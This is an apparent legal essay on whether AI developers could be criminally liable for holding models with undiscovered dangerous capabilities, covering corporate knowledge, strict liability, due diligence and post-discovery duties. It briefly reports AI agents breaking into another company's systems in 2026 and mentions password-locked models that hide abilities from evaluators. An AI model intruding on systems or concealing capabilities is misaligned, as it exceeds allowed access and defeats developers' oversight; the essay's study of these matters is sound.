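American federal law holds companies responsible for much of what their employees do and know. The Supreme Court held in 1909 that a railroad company was criminally liable for illegal rebates that its assistant traffic manager had arranged. According to Just Security, the rule covers crimes that employees commit within the scope of their employment and at least partly for the company's benefit. Lawyers call it *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer." Courts attribute employees' knowledge to the company in much the same way, and the employee need not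 be senior.

Under this rule the developer in D probably knows what its model can do. The company hired the evaluator to look for dangerous capabilities, so the discovery was part of the job. The case would be more doubtful if a salesperson had overheard it at lunch. Courts sometimes decline to attribute an employee's knowledge to a company when the employee was acting entirely against it. The developer could argue for this exception if, for example, the evaluator kept quiet in order to sell the attack to criminals. The exception would not cover an evaluator who simply forgot to send the report.

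This is a harsh result for a company whose executives had no idea. The argument for it is that the company chose the evaluator, designed the reporting system and benefits when both work well. The argument against it is that the rule ignores the quality of the reporting system. A company is as guilty when one employee disobeys a clear instruction to report as when it gave no instructions.

### Adding up what employees know

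The leading case for combining what different employees know, when no single employee knows enough, involved the Bank of New England. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough visited a Boston branch of the bank 31 times and withdrew more than $10,000 in cash each time, an amount banks had to report. He presented two to four checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports until it received a grand jury subpoena.

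The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew all of it. The jury acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers charged with helping him, but convicted the bank on 31 counts. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, Bownes (1987) called the instruction "not only proper but necessary," because large companies divide knowledge among many people.

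The bank objected that this would punish it for poor internal communication, which is negligence at most. But the instruction also required the jury to find that the bank acted willfully, either through an employee or through "flagrant organizational indifference." There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that a head teller knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because he was "a good customer." So the government may not have needed to combine different employees' knowledge, which makes the case a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests.

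The D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to follow it in a civil fraud case. SAIC, a large contractor, advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reusing radioactive material while also working with companies that stood to profit from that reuse. It had promised to disclose such conflicts. The trial judge told the jury to combine the employees' knowledge into "one collective pool of information." The appeals court threw out the fraud verdict because that instruction allowed SAIC to be held liable even if no individual knew about both the promise and the conflict, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to check.

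The court still left companies open to liability. The fraud statute defines knowledge to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, and Congress wanted it to cover "ostrich-like" conduct by executives who insulate themselves from their subordinates' actions. If a company's structure kept it from learning the truth, that may be evidence of either. A developer could be liable on this basis if it split its evaluators into separate teams and forbade them to compare results, but probably not if it did so to stop leaks and had one person who saw everything.

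In *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, the law professor Diamantis argues that supporters and critics of the collective knowledge doctrine often have different rules in mind. Suppose one teller knows that a customer withdrew $5,500, another knows about a second withdrawal of $5,500, and a third employee knows that the bank must report totals above $10,000. Combining their knowledge gives the bank all three facts, but someone still has to realize that the same customer made both withdrawals and add them up before concluding that the bank must file a report. A rule that only combines facts therefore achieves almost nothing, while a rule that also treats the company as knowing every conclusion that follows from them would make it all-knowing.

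AI testing makes the problem worse because the missing step is often an experiment. Suppose one team knows that the model can break into a company's network, and another knows that it can shut down a generator once it has access to the controls. It doesn't follow that the model can get from the network to the controls. The developer can learn whether it can only by running the full attack in a simulation. Even under the broadest version of collective knowledge, it would be hard to treat the developer as knowing the result of an experiment that nobody had run. Recklessness is a better fit if someone had both reports and ignored the obvious next test.

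### Senior managers in England

English courts traditionally looked for the "directing mind" of a company, which usually meant a director. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket had advertised washing powder at a reduced price, run out of the discounted packs and charged a customer the full price. The House of Lords held that the store's manager, who had failed to check, did not count as the company. The rule made it much easier to convict a small family firm than a corporation with hundreds of managers.

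In 2023 Parliament widened the rule for economic crimes such as fraud. A company is now guilty if a senior manager commits one of these crimes while acting within the scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the whole organization or a substantial part of it. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, set out to extend this rule to all offenses. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes the English position as narrower than the American one even after its recent widening.

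This rule is so narrow that the developer in version D would be acquitted unless the evaluator who saw the capability also ran a substantial part of the business, as the head of a large safety department might. The table shows how much the outcome depends on the rule and on whether one person knew about the capability or several people each had a piece of the evidence.

| Rule | One evaluator saw the capability | Three employees each hold part of the evidence |
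| --- | --- | --- |
| *Respondeat superior* | The company knows | The company does not know |
| Collective knowledge, facts only | The company knows | The company does not know |
| Collective knowledge, with inferences | The company knows | It knows if the parts are enough to show the capability |
| D.C. Circuit's approach to fraud | The company knows | It is liable if it was reckless or deliberately ignorant |
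| England's senior-manager rule | Only if the evaluator is a senior manager | The company does not know |

### Officers who were never told

Prosecutors might prefer to charge the executives. If the statute requires knowledge, the executives in version D have a good defense, because the law normally attributes an employee's knowledge to the company and not to other employees. Some public welfare statutes don't require knowledge, so officers can be guilty under them because of their position.

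*United States v. Park* (1975) is the main authority. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him about them, and found more when they returned. Park said he had consulted his staff, learned that the responsible vice president was dealing with the problem, and did not see what more he could usefully have done. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. The government had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so, but not that he took part in it or knew about it. As Slabe notes, an officer can defend himself by raising evidence that he was powerless.

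Under a similar statute, the chief executive in version D would have a weak defense, because she could have required evaluators to send alarming results straight to her. Her best argument would be that she had required this and the evaluator disobeyed, so she could not have prevented the violation even with great care. Park's position was weaker because he had received a letter about the rodents. He also knew about earlier problems at another warehouse, which suggested that his system for delegating sanitation was not working.

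Park's case does not help a prosecutor whose statute requires knowledge, because it makes officers responsible for an offense that already has no mental-state requirement. His light penalty also made this easier to accept. A court that read the statute in the working case to require knowledge because of its long prison sentence would have no reason to drop that requirement for executives.

### Warning signs as knowledge

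Developers now produce huge numbers of test records, many of which nobody reads. Slabe recounts that in 2026, after agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and found three intrusions it had not noticed. The evidence was already in its records. Such records would not count as knowledge under *respondeat superior*, which requires a person who knew.

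Several proposals would give these signals more legal weight. Diamantis would sometimes treat a company as knowing something that none of its employees knows. This would depend on how much it would have cost the company to collect the information and draw the conclusion, and on whether similar companies had systems that could do so. Under this test, a developer whose software flags successful attacks, as its competitors' software does, could be treated as knowing about a flagged result that nobody opened. A small company with thousands of unsorted transcripts probably could not be treated as knowing what they contain. The proposal is sensible, but it comes close to punishing negligence as if it were knowledge. A legislature that wants to punish negligence could do so explicitly and set a penalty suited to it.

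*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts use evidence about the AI system itself. They would consider how the system predicts the effects of its actions, as a stand-in for foresight, and how its safeguards work, as a stand-in for the care its developer took. The safeguards are useful evidence of what people at the company believed, because people chose them. If a developer built a filter to block questions about nerve agents, somebody presumably thought the model might answer them. The model's predictions are weaker evidence of what anyone believed, because a model may be able to predict in detail how an attack would unfold even if nobody has ever asked it to, as in version B.

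The same difficulty will arise when AI agents do the testing. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 tests overnight, finds a working attack and records it in a file that no person opens. Slabe discusses a separate proposal by Diamantis to treat a company's AI systems much like employees, so that what they do counts as the company's conduct. Slabe points out that the company's mental state would still have to be established, and Diamantis would infer it from a pattern of harmful conduct. A single unread file is not a pattern, and in the working case no one has been harmed. A legislature could more simply require a named person to review every result above a stated level of danger within a few days. If nobody opened the file, the developer would have broken that duty, and the prosecution would not need to prove that anyone knew what was in it.

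## Liability without knowledge and the defense of due diligence

A legislature can avoid arguments about who at a company knew what by making knowledge irrelevant to guilt. British and American courts have convicted people on that basis since the 1840s, mostly for public welfare offenses, which are breaches of rules on food, drugs, traffic, pollution and other everyday dangers. Under such a rule, the developers in versions A and B of the working case are both guilty. Some countries allow a due-diligence defense, which acquits defendants who show they took all reasonable care. Unlike a knowledge requirement, which treats the two developers alike, this defense can distinguish the developer in A, which tested, from the one in B, which didn't.

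### Adulterated tobacco and milk

One of the first public welfare cases, *R v Woodrow* (1846), was about possession. An English court held a dealer liable for possessing adulterated tobacco, although he had bought it as genuine and had no reason to suspect otherwise. American courts soon also held liable a Connecticut tavernkeeper who sold liquor to a habitual drunkard without knowing he was one, and Massachusetts milk sellers who didn't know that their milk was adulterated.

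In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court explained the trend by noting that powerful machinery, fast traffic, crowded cities and widely distributed goods had made it possible for one careless person to injure many strangers. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that many breaches of the new rules injured nobody directly and only created a danger, which was the same whatever the offender intended. The offender could usually have prevented the danger with reasonable care. Penalties were commonly small, and a conviction did little damage to a person's reputation. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978) adds the argument that if prosecutors had to prove what each offender was thinking, almost everyone would escape and the courts would have no time for anything else.

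These reasons only partly apply to AI developers. A dangerous model could harm far more people than a bad batch of milk, and outsiders would struggle to prove what a developer's staff knew. But Jackson assumed that reasonable care would usually prevent the offense, and the developer in A has already taken it. The penalty for possessing something that could help cause mass harm is also unlikely to be light. In 1918, Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, recognized that strict liability might not justify severe penalties. He upheld moderate fines for employers who broke a labor law unintentionally, but left open whether the state could imprison them.

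### The scrap collector and the schoolteacher

In 1948, Joseph Morissette took three tons of rusting practice-bomb casings from an Air Force bombing range in Michigan, where he had been hunting deer, and sold them for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge would not let his lawyer argue this to the jury, which convicted him of stealing government property.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Theft is an ancient crime for which courts had always required intent, so the requirement applied even though Congress had not mentioned it. Jackson added that silence may mean something different in a statute that creates a new kind of offense. That limits how much the case can help an AI developer, since an offense of possessing a dangerous model would have no common-law history. Staples's case about the converted rifle would help the developer more.

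The leading English authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), which came less than a year after Warner's case. Stephanie Sweet, a schoolteacher, rented a farmhouse near Oxford, let rooms to tenants and kept one room for occasional visits. Police found cannabis at the farmhouse, and someone had been smoking it in her hookah. The prosecution accepted that she knew nothing about this, but magistrates convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises used for smoking cannabis and fined her £25.

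The prosecution's lawyer argued that Parliament wanted to pressure thoughtless landlords. He admitted that strict rules could catch a "luckless victim", such as someone who collects a friend's prescription without knowing that the pharmacist has put LSD in the bottle. He still preferred strict rules, because a court can convict an innocent person and then impose no punishment.

The House of Lords quashed the conviction, holding that an offense requires a mental state unless Parliament must have intended otherwise. *Mens Rea essential element of statutory Offence* includes Lord Reid's warning that plainly unjust convictions undermine public confidence in the law.

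Lord Diplock's statement of the presumption would separate versions A and B. He would acquit a defendant who honestly believed, on reasonable grounds, in facts that would have made the act innocent. The developer in A had such a belief, based on its tests. The developer in B may never have thought about the capability, in which case it had no such belief. If it assumed that its model was harmless, it would need a better ground for that belief than not having looked for the capability.

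### The stun gun and the torch

English courts don't apply this presumption to guns. Danny Deyemi and Annie Edwards had a stun gun that they said they had mistaken for a flashlight. They pleaded guilty after the trial judge ruled that liability was strict, and then appealed. According to LCCSA's *R v (1) Danny Deyemi (2) Annie Edwards* (2007), the prosecution had to prove only that they possessed the object and that it was a prohibited weapon, not that they knew or could have known it was one. According to *Deyemi and Another, Regina v*, another summary of the case, the Court of Appeal reasoned that Parliament had intended a "draconian prohibition" to control dangerous weapons.

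If courts treated AI models like guns, the developer in A would be guilty even if it showed that no existing test would have revealed the capability.

Later courts have kept to the rule. LCCSA's *R v Nasir Zahid* (2010) reports that a man's belief that he was carrying something innocent was no defense to possessing prohibited ammunition. The Court of Appeal in *R v Gregory* (2011) notes that the UK Supreme Court refused to hear Zahid's case, and suggests that a person who snatches a gun from a man shooting in a school might have a defense of necessity. That defense would excuse someone who acts in an emergency, but it would not help someone who doesn't know what he has.

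The prosecution must still prove possession. In *Jenkins v Director of Public Prosecutions & Anor* (2020), a passenger took out a stun gun in Stuart Jenkins's car. He told her to get it away from him, and she put it in the glove compartment. Police stopped them about ten minutes later. The High Court upheld his conviction because he knew the object was there and chose to drive on with it. An AI developer that keeps its weights on its own servers has far more control than Jenkins did.

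Deyemi and Edwards would have had a defense under the U.S. Supreme Court's rule in Staples's case, which requires proof that the owner knew his weapon had the features that made it illegal. But Elliot Parrilla went to prison under New York's gravity knife law for a similar mistake, so American law is not always more lenient.

The penalties for gun possession are also hard to reconcile with the idea that strict liability is for minor offenses. Allan Turnbull paid £12 online for a stun gun disguised as a torch, tried it on himself and left it in a rucksack for two years. The Law Society of Scotland's *Five year sentence upheld for possessing £12 disguised stun gun* reports that he received the mandatory five years because he could not show exceptional circumstances. Turnbull knew what he had bought. A judge could perhaps treat real ignorance as an exceptional circumstance at sentencing, but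 the person would already have been convicted.

### Passive possession in Washington

Few courts have barred legislatures from making possession a strict-liability crime. The Washington Supreme Court did so for drugs in *State v. Blake* (2021), the case of the woman with methamphetamine in her secondhand jeans. *In Washington, Simple Possession Is No Longer So Simple* reports that the court held, five to four, that the state could not punish "wholly innocent and passive nonconduct" in this way. The court relied on the due process guarantees of the state and federal constitutions.

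The court could have saved the statute by reading a knowledge requirement into it. The ABA Journal's *'Cataclysmic' decision striking down strict liability drug law* explains that the majority thought the court's earlier decisions ruled this out, because they had held that the legislature intended strict liability. Justice Debra Stephens would have overruled those decisions instead. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch State of Washington v Blake* reports her complaint that the majority confused the mental state with the prohibited act. The U.S. Supreme Court has struck down a strict-liability crime only once, so other states need not follow Washington.

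An AI developer would find it hard to use the decision even in Washington. Blake said that she did not know the drugs existed, and her possession was almost entirely passive because she was only wearing a pair of jeans. The developer knows that it has a model and spent months making it. Its best argument would be that a long prison sentence is as unjust for someone who does not know what a model can do as for someone who does not know she has drugs. Someone who unknowingly has a copy of the weights on an old hard drive is in a position closer to Blake's.

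### The city dump and the lobsters

The city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, hired a company to dispose of its garbage. The company covered freshwater springs with fill and piled waste on top, to within twenty feet of a creek. This polluted the water, and prosecutors charged both the city and the company.

Justice Brian Dickson, writing for the Supreme Court of Canada, thought that judges had too often seen no option between requiring proof of a guilty mind and convicting without regard to fault. He recognized three categories of offense. For true crimes, the prosecution must prove a mental state such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. For most public welfare offenses, it must prove only the prohibited act, and the defendant can avoid conviction by proving that he took all reasonable care. For offenses of "absolute liability", reasonable care is no defense, but an offense belongs in this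 category only if the legislature made that clear. Canadians reserve the term "strict liability" for the second category. *Justifications for Imposing Strict and Absolute Criminal Liability* (Wong, 2024) points out that English courts use it for offenses that allow no defense based on the defendant's state of mind.

Dickson put pollution in the middle category and ordered a new trial, because nobody had yet asked whether the city had been careful.

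Dickson also discussed an earlier possession case that resembles version B. Pierce Fisheries had more than 60,000 pounds of lobsters on its premises, and some were smaller than the law allowed. The company knew it had the lobsters but not that some were undersized. It lost, even though Canadian law required knowledge for drug possession, as Beaver's case had shown. Dickson read the decision as leaving room for a defense if a company had done everything possible to find out. Pierce Fisheries had not, since employees were handling the lobsters and some of the small ones were already crated for shipment. The developer in B also had its model available and didn't test it, although testing a model is much harder than measuring a lobster.

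A speeding case is closer to version A. The driver, Hickey, relied on his speedometer, which showed him under the limit. A police officer tested it at the scene and found it broken. One Ontario court acquitted Hickey because his mistake was reasonable, but a higher court restored the conviction, holding that speeding was an offense of absolute liability. The developer in A also trusted an instrument that gave a low reading, and would have a defense under Dickson's middle category if trusting the test was reasonable.

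Ignorance alone would not establish the defense. Dickson cited a British Columbia decision about selling liquor to a man banned from buying it. The seller had to show he had made honest and reasonable efforts to use the information the government supplied about banned buyers. By the same reasoning, the developer in B would have to explain what it did to learn about its model, or why a reasonable developer would have done nothing.

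In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that combining absolute liability with imprisonment violated the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. A Canadian legislature that wanted to imprison people for possessing a dangerous model would therefore ordinarily have to allow at least a defense of reasonable care.

### Who has to prove the care

Dickson made the defendant prove due diligence on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). He thought this fair because the defendant usually knows best what precautions it took, particularly if it is a large corporation. Kehoe's *Ellis Don and Strict Liability for Provincial Offences* discusses an Ontario appeal court's ruling that placing this burden on the defendant violated the presumption of innocence. Canada's Supreme Court upheld the burden in another case in 1991 and reversed the Ontario ruling the next year.

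The House of Lords took a stricter view of a reverse burden in *R v Lambert* (2001), where the crime was serious enough to carry a possible life sentence. Steven Lambert was carrying a bag with two kilograms of cocaine and said he thought it held scrap gold. Section 28 of the Misuse of Drugs Act required him to "prove" that he neither knew nor had reason to suspect what was in it. A majority of the judges thought making him prove this would conflict with the presumption of innocence, so they read "prove" down to mean that a defendant only had to point to enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution would then have to disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt. Lambert still lost his appeal, because his trial had taken place before the Human Rights Act came into force.

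Suppose a jury thinks there is a 40% chance that a defendant's story is true. If he has to prove it, the jury must convict him, because the story is probably false. If he only has to raise it, the jury must acquit him, because a 40% chance of innocence is a reasonable doubt.

Dickson's reason for the reverse burden is stronger for an AI company than it was for Lambert, who may have had little to offer except his own word. A developer can keep its test plans, prompts and results, and it knows in advance that it may need them. The reverse burden is harder on a small developer that tested carefully but kept poor records, and such a developer might lose in version A. If the penalty were prison, Lambert's case would be a good reason to make the prosecution disprove the developer's account.

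### The argument for convicting careful developers

The best argument against a due-diligence defense starts from the fact that nobody has to train a frontier model. A company that trains one expects to profit from it and decides how much danger to accept, while the people an attack might kill have no say. The defense lets the company ignore any danger that remains after a reasonable test. If the company could be convicted despite the test, it would have to consider that danger when deciding whether to train the model.

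Dickson found no evidence for the usual claim that absolute liability makes people more careful, and he doubted that someone already taking every reasonable precaution would take more. He also thought the rule saved little time, since courts hear evidence of care at sentencing and might as well hear it before deciding guilt. But these points don't fully answer the argument about whether to train the model, because a company with no further precautions to take might still be able to choose a less dangerous project.

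The trouble with this rule is that chance determines who is guilty. Suppose 100 developers each test as well as anyone can, and each is left with an independent 2% chance that its model has the prohibited capability. On average two of them are guilty, and the chance that at least one is guilty is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The guilty developers acted no differently from the innocent ones. If the legislature considers a 2% risk too high, it can require a license or forbid the training, and all 100 developers will then know in advance what the law allows.

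Andrew Ashworth, a British scholar of criminal law, argues more broadly that many possession offenses meant to prevent serious harm are unfair, because possession is several steps away from any injury and somebody must usually still decide to use the thing. He makes exceptions for offenses that require a further criminal intention and for those that punish a failure to safeguard a dangerous object.

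A defender of strict rules could reply that a gun owner decides whether to fire his gun, while a developer can't control what a thief does with stolen weights. A dangerous model therefore creates a risk even if its owner is peaceful. That is a fair point, but it mostly supports a duty to guard the weights, which Ashworth's second exception would allow. It's also hard to blame someone for failing to guard something he had good reason to think was harmless. The developer in A would probably protect its model from ordinary theft but would have no reason to prepare for theft by a foreign intelligence service.

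Wong considers strict liability unfair on its face but sometimes justified. He suggests that courts interpret statutes to include a "halfway house" defense as a compromise between requiring full proof of a guilty mind and convicting regardless of fault.

AI has revived the debate. After the 2026 break-in by agents built on OpenAI's models, one proposal would treat anyone who deploys a model as having done whatever the model does, for crimes as well as civil claims. If a crime requires intent, a court would ask whether the model had it, even if nobody at the company did. Supporters say this would push companies to invest in real safeguards instead of paperwork that makes them look blameless.

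Critics answered that if a dog bites someone, its owner should pay the medical bills, but the law should not treat him as if he had bitten the victim himself. Some asked what criminal law would add if the usual penalty were a fine. They also expected individuals who deployed a model to set up a company just to take on the liability. Others pointed out that prosecutors can already charge malicious users under ordinary criminal law, so a no-fault rule would mainly affect developers who acted in good faith. They preferred a fault-based rule under which the developer would have to prove it was not at fault.

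The proposal would not apply to versions A or B, because nobody has deployed the model and it hasn't done anything. A strict possession offense is harsher, since a developer could be convicted even if the model had only answered test questions, just as the dog owner in the critics' example would be guilty before the dog had bitten anyone.

### Reasonable care in testing

Dickson required a corporation to have a "proper system" to prevent the offense and to take reasonable steps to make sure that the system worked. The defense depends on the care taken by the people who direct the company. It therefore fails if a developer's executives gave a conscientious evaluator too little time and equipment, but it may still succeed if an evaluator ignored good instructions.

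For a model developer, such a system would start with a written decision about which dangers to test for and why. The developer would have to test a version of the model without refusal training, using the tools, retries and prompting that a competent attacker would use. If it planned to publish the weights, it would also have to fine-tune the model, because anyone could do so after publication. A court would more readily expect steps that cost little. Skipping a published method that takes $36 of computing is hard to call reasonable when the danger is mass harm.

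Hickey's broken speedometer suggests also checking the test itself. The developer could run it on another model known to have the ability. If that model fails too, the test is too weak to show whether the new model has the ability. Developers could also train a model to hide an ability behind a password, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, and see whether their own evaluators can find it.

To show due diligence, a developer that hired outside testers would also have to choose competent ones, give them proper access and read their reports. Dickson wrote that a city can't escape responsibility by contracting out the work, and that a large corporation giving dangerous waste to a small, inexperienced contractor is in a very different position from a householder who pays for garbage collection.

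Courts would also have to resist hindsight. *The Due Diligence Defence* contrasts judges, who look back at an accident, with businesses, which have to design a system for "as yet unknown events". Dated records of what the developer considered and rejected would help a judge see the problem as it looked at the time.

The developer in B could still have a defense if its model were small and built to sort invoices, and nobody had seen a similar model do anything dangerous. It would be much harder to excuse a company that trained a frontier model in late 2026 without testing whether the model could hack. The table assumes that the prosecution has proved possession and that the model has the capability.

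| Rule | A: tested, found nothing | B: never tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defense of care, as in *Deyemi* | Guilty | Guilty |
| Lord Diplock's presumption in *Sweet v Parsley* | Not guilty | Guilty unless it had reasonable grounds to believe the model harmless |
| Canadian due diligence, which the developer must prove | Not guilty if it proves that its tests were reasonable | Guilty unless it proves that a reasonable developer would not have tested |
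| Section 28 after *Lambert* | Not guilty unless the prosecution proves that it had reason to suspect | Guilty only if the prosecution proves that it had reason to suspect |

Section 28, in the last row, is more lenient toward the developer in B than the Canadian rule is. A company that has never examined its model may have seen nothing suspicious, and that can be enough for a defense under section 28.

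### Defects that nobody could have discovered

European product liability law has a defense that resembles due diligence but can produce opposite results. The EU's Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People who suffer injury or certain other losses from a defective product can claim compensation without proving the manufacturer was at fault. They must generally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, although a court can presume some of this if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult. Nobody could bring a claim in version A or B, because the model has injured no one.

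It's uncertain whether a dangerous capability would count as a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a kitchen knife isn't defective just because someone can stab a person with it. The argument for a defect would be stronger if an AI office assistant turned out to be able to shut down a hospital's computers.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product went on the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that a similar defense in the previous directive depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the manufacturer knew or what its industry normally did. An adviser to the court gave the example of research that a Manchurian academic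 had published only in Chinese in a local journal, which a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to know. A manufacturer could reasonably be expected to know about a method for eliciting capabilities if it had been posted in English on a public website.

Suppose the developers in A and B released their models and attackers used them to cause harm. The developer in A may have tested as well as its competitors and still missed a capability that a published method would have revealed. It could have a due diligence defense in Canada but none under the directive. The developer in B made no effort, but it could escape liability under the directive if no method then in existence could have revealed the capability.

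Even careful developers may find the European defense narrow. In 2001 an English judge applied the older law to claims by people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Some were infected when no screening test could identify infected blood. The judge rejected the defense because doctors already knew that some blood carried the infection, though they could not tell which bags did. On that reasoning, if researchers already knew that models of a certain kind sometimes had a dangerous capability, a developer could not rely on the defense merely because it was unable to detect that capability in its own model. The decision doesn't bind courts in the EU, but Germany's highest civil court had reasoned similarly in 1995 about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a tiny crack.

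## What the holder must do after finding out

A developer that doesn't know what its model can do may have a good defense, but the defense weakens once the developer finds out. Possession law then usually allows the holder a short time to get rid of the item.

The Model Penal Code doesn't specify how long that time is or what the holder should do with the thing. Rules on dangerous pathogens and on child sexual abuse images are more specific.

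### Seven days for a pathogen

American laboratories must register before they possess "select agents," a list of pathogens and toxins that includes Ebola, plague and ricin. According to a report published by Congress, unregistered possession is punishable by up to ten years in prison. This rule is a problem for hospital laboratories, because they can't know that a patient's blood contains plague until they test it.

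The regulations therefore exempt laboratories that find a select agent in a specimen sent for diagnosis. eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, from the government's online edition of federal rules, sets out the conditions. The laboratory must destroy the agent by a recognized method or transfer it under the program's rules within seven calendar days of identifying it, or within 30 days for botulinum toxin and some staphylococcal toxins. Until then it must secure the agent against theft, loss and release. It must also report the find to federal officials and to whoever supplied the specimen, and file a form within seven days. It must make the first report immediately for smallpox, Ebola, plague and several others.

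The seven days start when the laboratory identifies the agent, so an unidentified sample can sit in its refrigerator for a month without breaking the rule. But the exemption doesn't cover a vial forgotten in a freezer, because nobody sent it for diagnosis. The Federal Register (2024) reports at least 100 such finds since 2003. Many were left behind by staff who had since left the laboratory, and some were labeled with names that scientists no longer use.

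In that notice, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) proposed requiring anyone who discovers an unregistered select agent to report it immediately. The proposal offered no protection to people who reported, and the new form would help officials "assess regulatory violations." The regulations in force in August 2026 still did not include this duty.

### Smallpox in a cold room

The best-known find took place on July 1, 2014, on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda, Maryland. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was about to move its laboratories, and one of its scientists was clearing out a shared cold room. At about 12:30 p.m. he looked into cardboard boxes that weren't his and found glass vials, one of them labeled "Variola," the name of the virus that causes smallpox.

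Six of the 327 vials held smallpox. FDA (2016) used their labels to date them to between about 1946 and 1964, so they are older than the building, but it could not establish who had made them or how they got there. The World Health Organization had declared smallpox eradicated in 1980 and recommended that only two centers, one American and one Russian, keep the virus.

The scientist told his division director, who emailed a supervisor asking to talk when she returned to her office. They spoke to her at about 5 p.m. She called the NIH official responsible for select agents, sealed the boxes inside a larger one with packaging tape and carried it by hand to a registered high-containment laboratory. The vials were there by 6 p.m., and within 35 minutes the official had reached the FBI and the CDC. The CDC took the six vials a week later and destroyed them in February 2015 in front of World Health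 Organization observers. Government laboratories kept 116 of the other vials for research.

The FDA's review criticized the hours of delay and the packaging. It also found that no single person had been responsible for the cold room, and that the agency had not made a complete inventory in 1980 or when the select-agent program began in 2003. Grens reports in *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* that another review judged the response appropriate despite weaknesses in security.

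Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone. The federal smallpox offense, as published by govinfo, applies only to people who possess the virus "knowingly." It also exempts conduct by or under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes FDA and NIH. Whoever put the vials in the boxes presumably knew what they were, but probably did so decades before Congress created the offense. After the vials were found, the people who found them had smallpox knowingly for about five and a half hours, and spent part of that time trying to reach someone who could take it.

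AI developers can lose track of model copies in the same way. Training leaves behind saved copies from earlier stages, and staff make more for experiments. A developer that deletes its main copy may still have a dangerous version in the folder of an engineer who left last year. Without an inventory, the developer could report in good faith that it had destroyed the model when copies remained.

### Prompt destruction and unreasonable delay

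American federal law on child sexual abuse images gives a person a defense if he possessed fewer than three items and acted "promptly and in good faith," according to the statute as reproduced by TRAC, a group that collects data on federal enforcement. He must either take reasonable steps to destroy each item or report the matter to a law enforcement agency and give it access to them. He may not keep a copy or let anyone else see the material. The D.C. Council's *Code of the District of Columbia* sets a slightly higher limit for the defense, at fewer than six photographs, or one film.

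The limit on numbers makes sense for individuals, since a person with hundreds of these images is unlikely to have come across them by accident. It makes much less sense for someone who downloads a billion images to train a model.

English law has no such limit. Under section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988, quoted in *Possession of indecent photograph of child* (2006), the accused has a defense if he proves that he was sent the image without asking for it and that he "did not keep it for an unreasonable time." He doesn't have to report the image. Cyprian Okoro, whose phone held illegal videos in a password-protected folder, relied on this defense. He had received one video in November 2012, and it was still on the phone when police took it nine months later. He said he had meant to delete the video and had moved it to the folder by mistake. The Court of Appeal records that the jury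 convicted him.

Robyn Williams, a senior police officer in London, had an illegal video on her phone for only two days. Her sister, Jennifer Hodge, had sent it to her in February 2018 because she was horrified by it and wanted it reported. According to the Court of Appeal's *William & Ors v R* (2021), Williams had the opening image on her screen for 12 seconds, and within a minute she tried to call her sister. She said at trial that she had never registered what it was. The jury did not believe her, and the judge ordered 200 hours of unpaid work. Because she denied knowing about the video, the jury did not have to decide whether two days was an unreasonable time. A developer that says it never noticed a capability could likewise find it awkward to argue that it dealt with the capability quickly.

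Hodge tried to raise the alarm by sending the video to sixteen other people and asking them to post it so that the man in it would go to prison. One recipient went to the police, but a jury convicted Hodge of distributing the video. A developer that published a working attack to prove that its model was dangerous would be making a similar mistake.

| Rule | Who can use it | Time allowed | What the holder must do |
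| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US select-agent exemption | A laboratory that identifies a listed agent in a diagnostic specimen | Seven days, or 30 for certain toxins | Report it, secure it, and destroy or transfer it |
| US defense for abuse images | A person with fewer than three items | "Promptly" | Destroy them, or report them and give police access |
| English defense for unsolicited images | A person who did not ask for the image | Not "an unreasonable time" | Get rid of it |

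### Abuse images in training data

AI researchers have already discovered illegal material in data they had held innocently for years. In 2022, the German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion web links with captions, which was used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse images. He had compared digital fingerprints of the linked images with databases of known abuse material and found more than 3,200 suspected images, about 1,000 of which outside organizations confirmed.

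LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, from which it had removed 2,236 links with the help of child-protection groups. LAION could argue that it had only ever had links, but a developer that had downloaded the linked images could not. That developer also had far too many images to qualify for the federal defense, however quickly it deleted them. It would have had to rely on its earlier ignorance and on prosecutors' good sense. Thiel's report also made ignorance less plausible for everyone else who had a copy, because anyone who read about the report now had reason to check.

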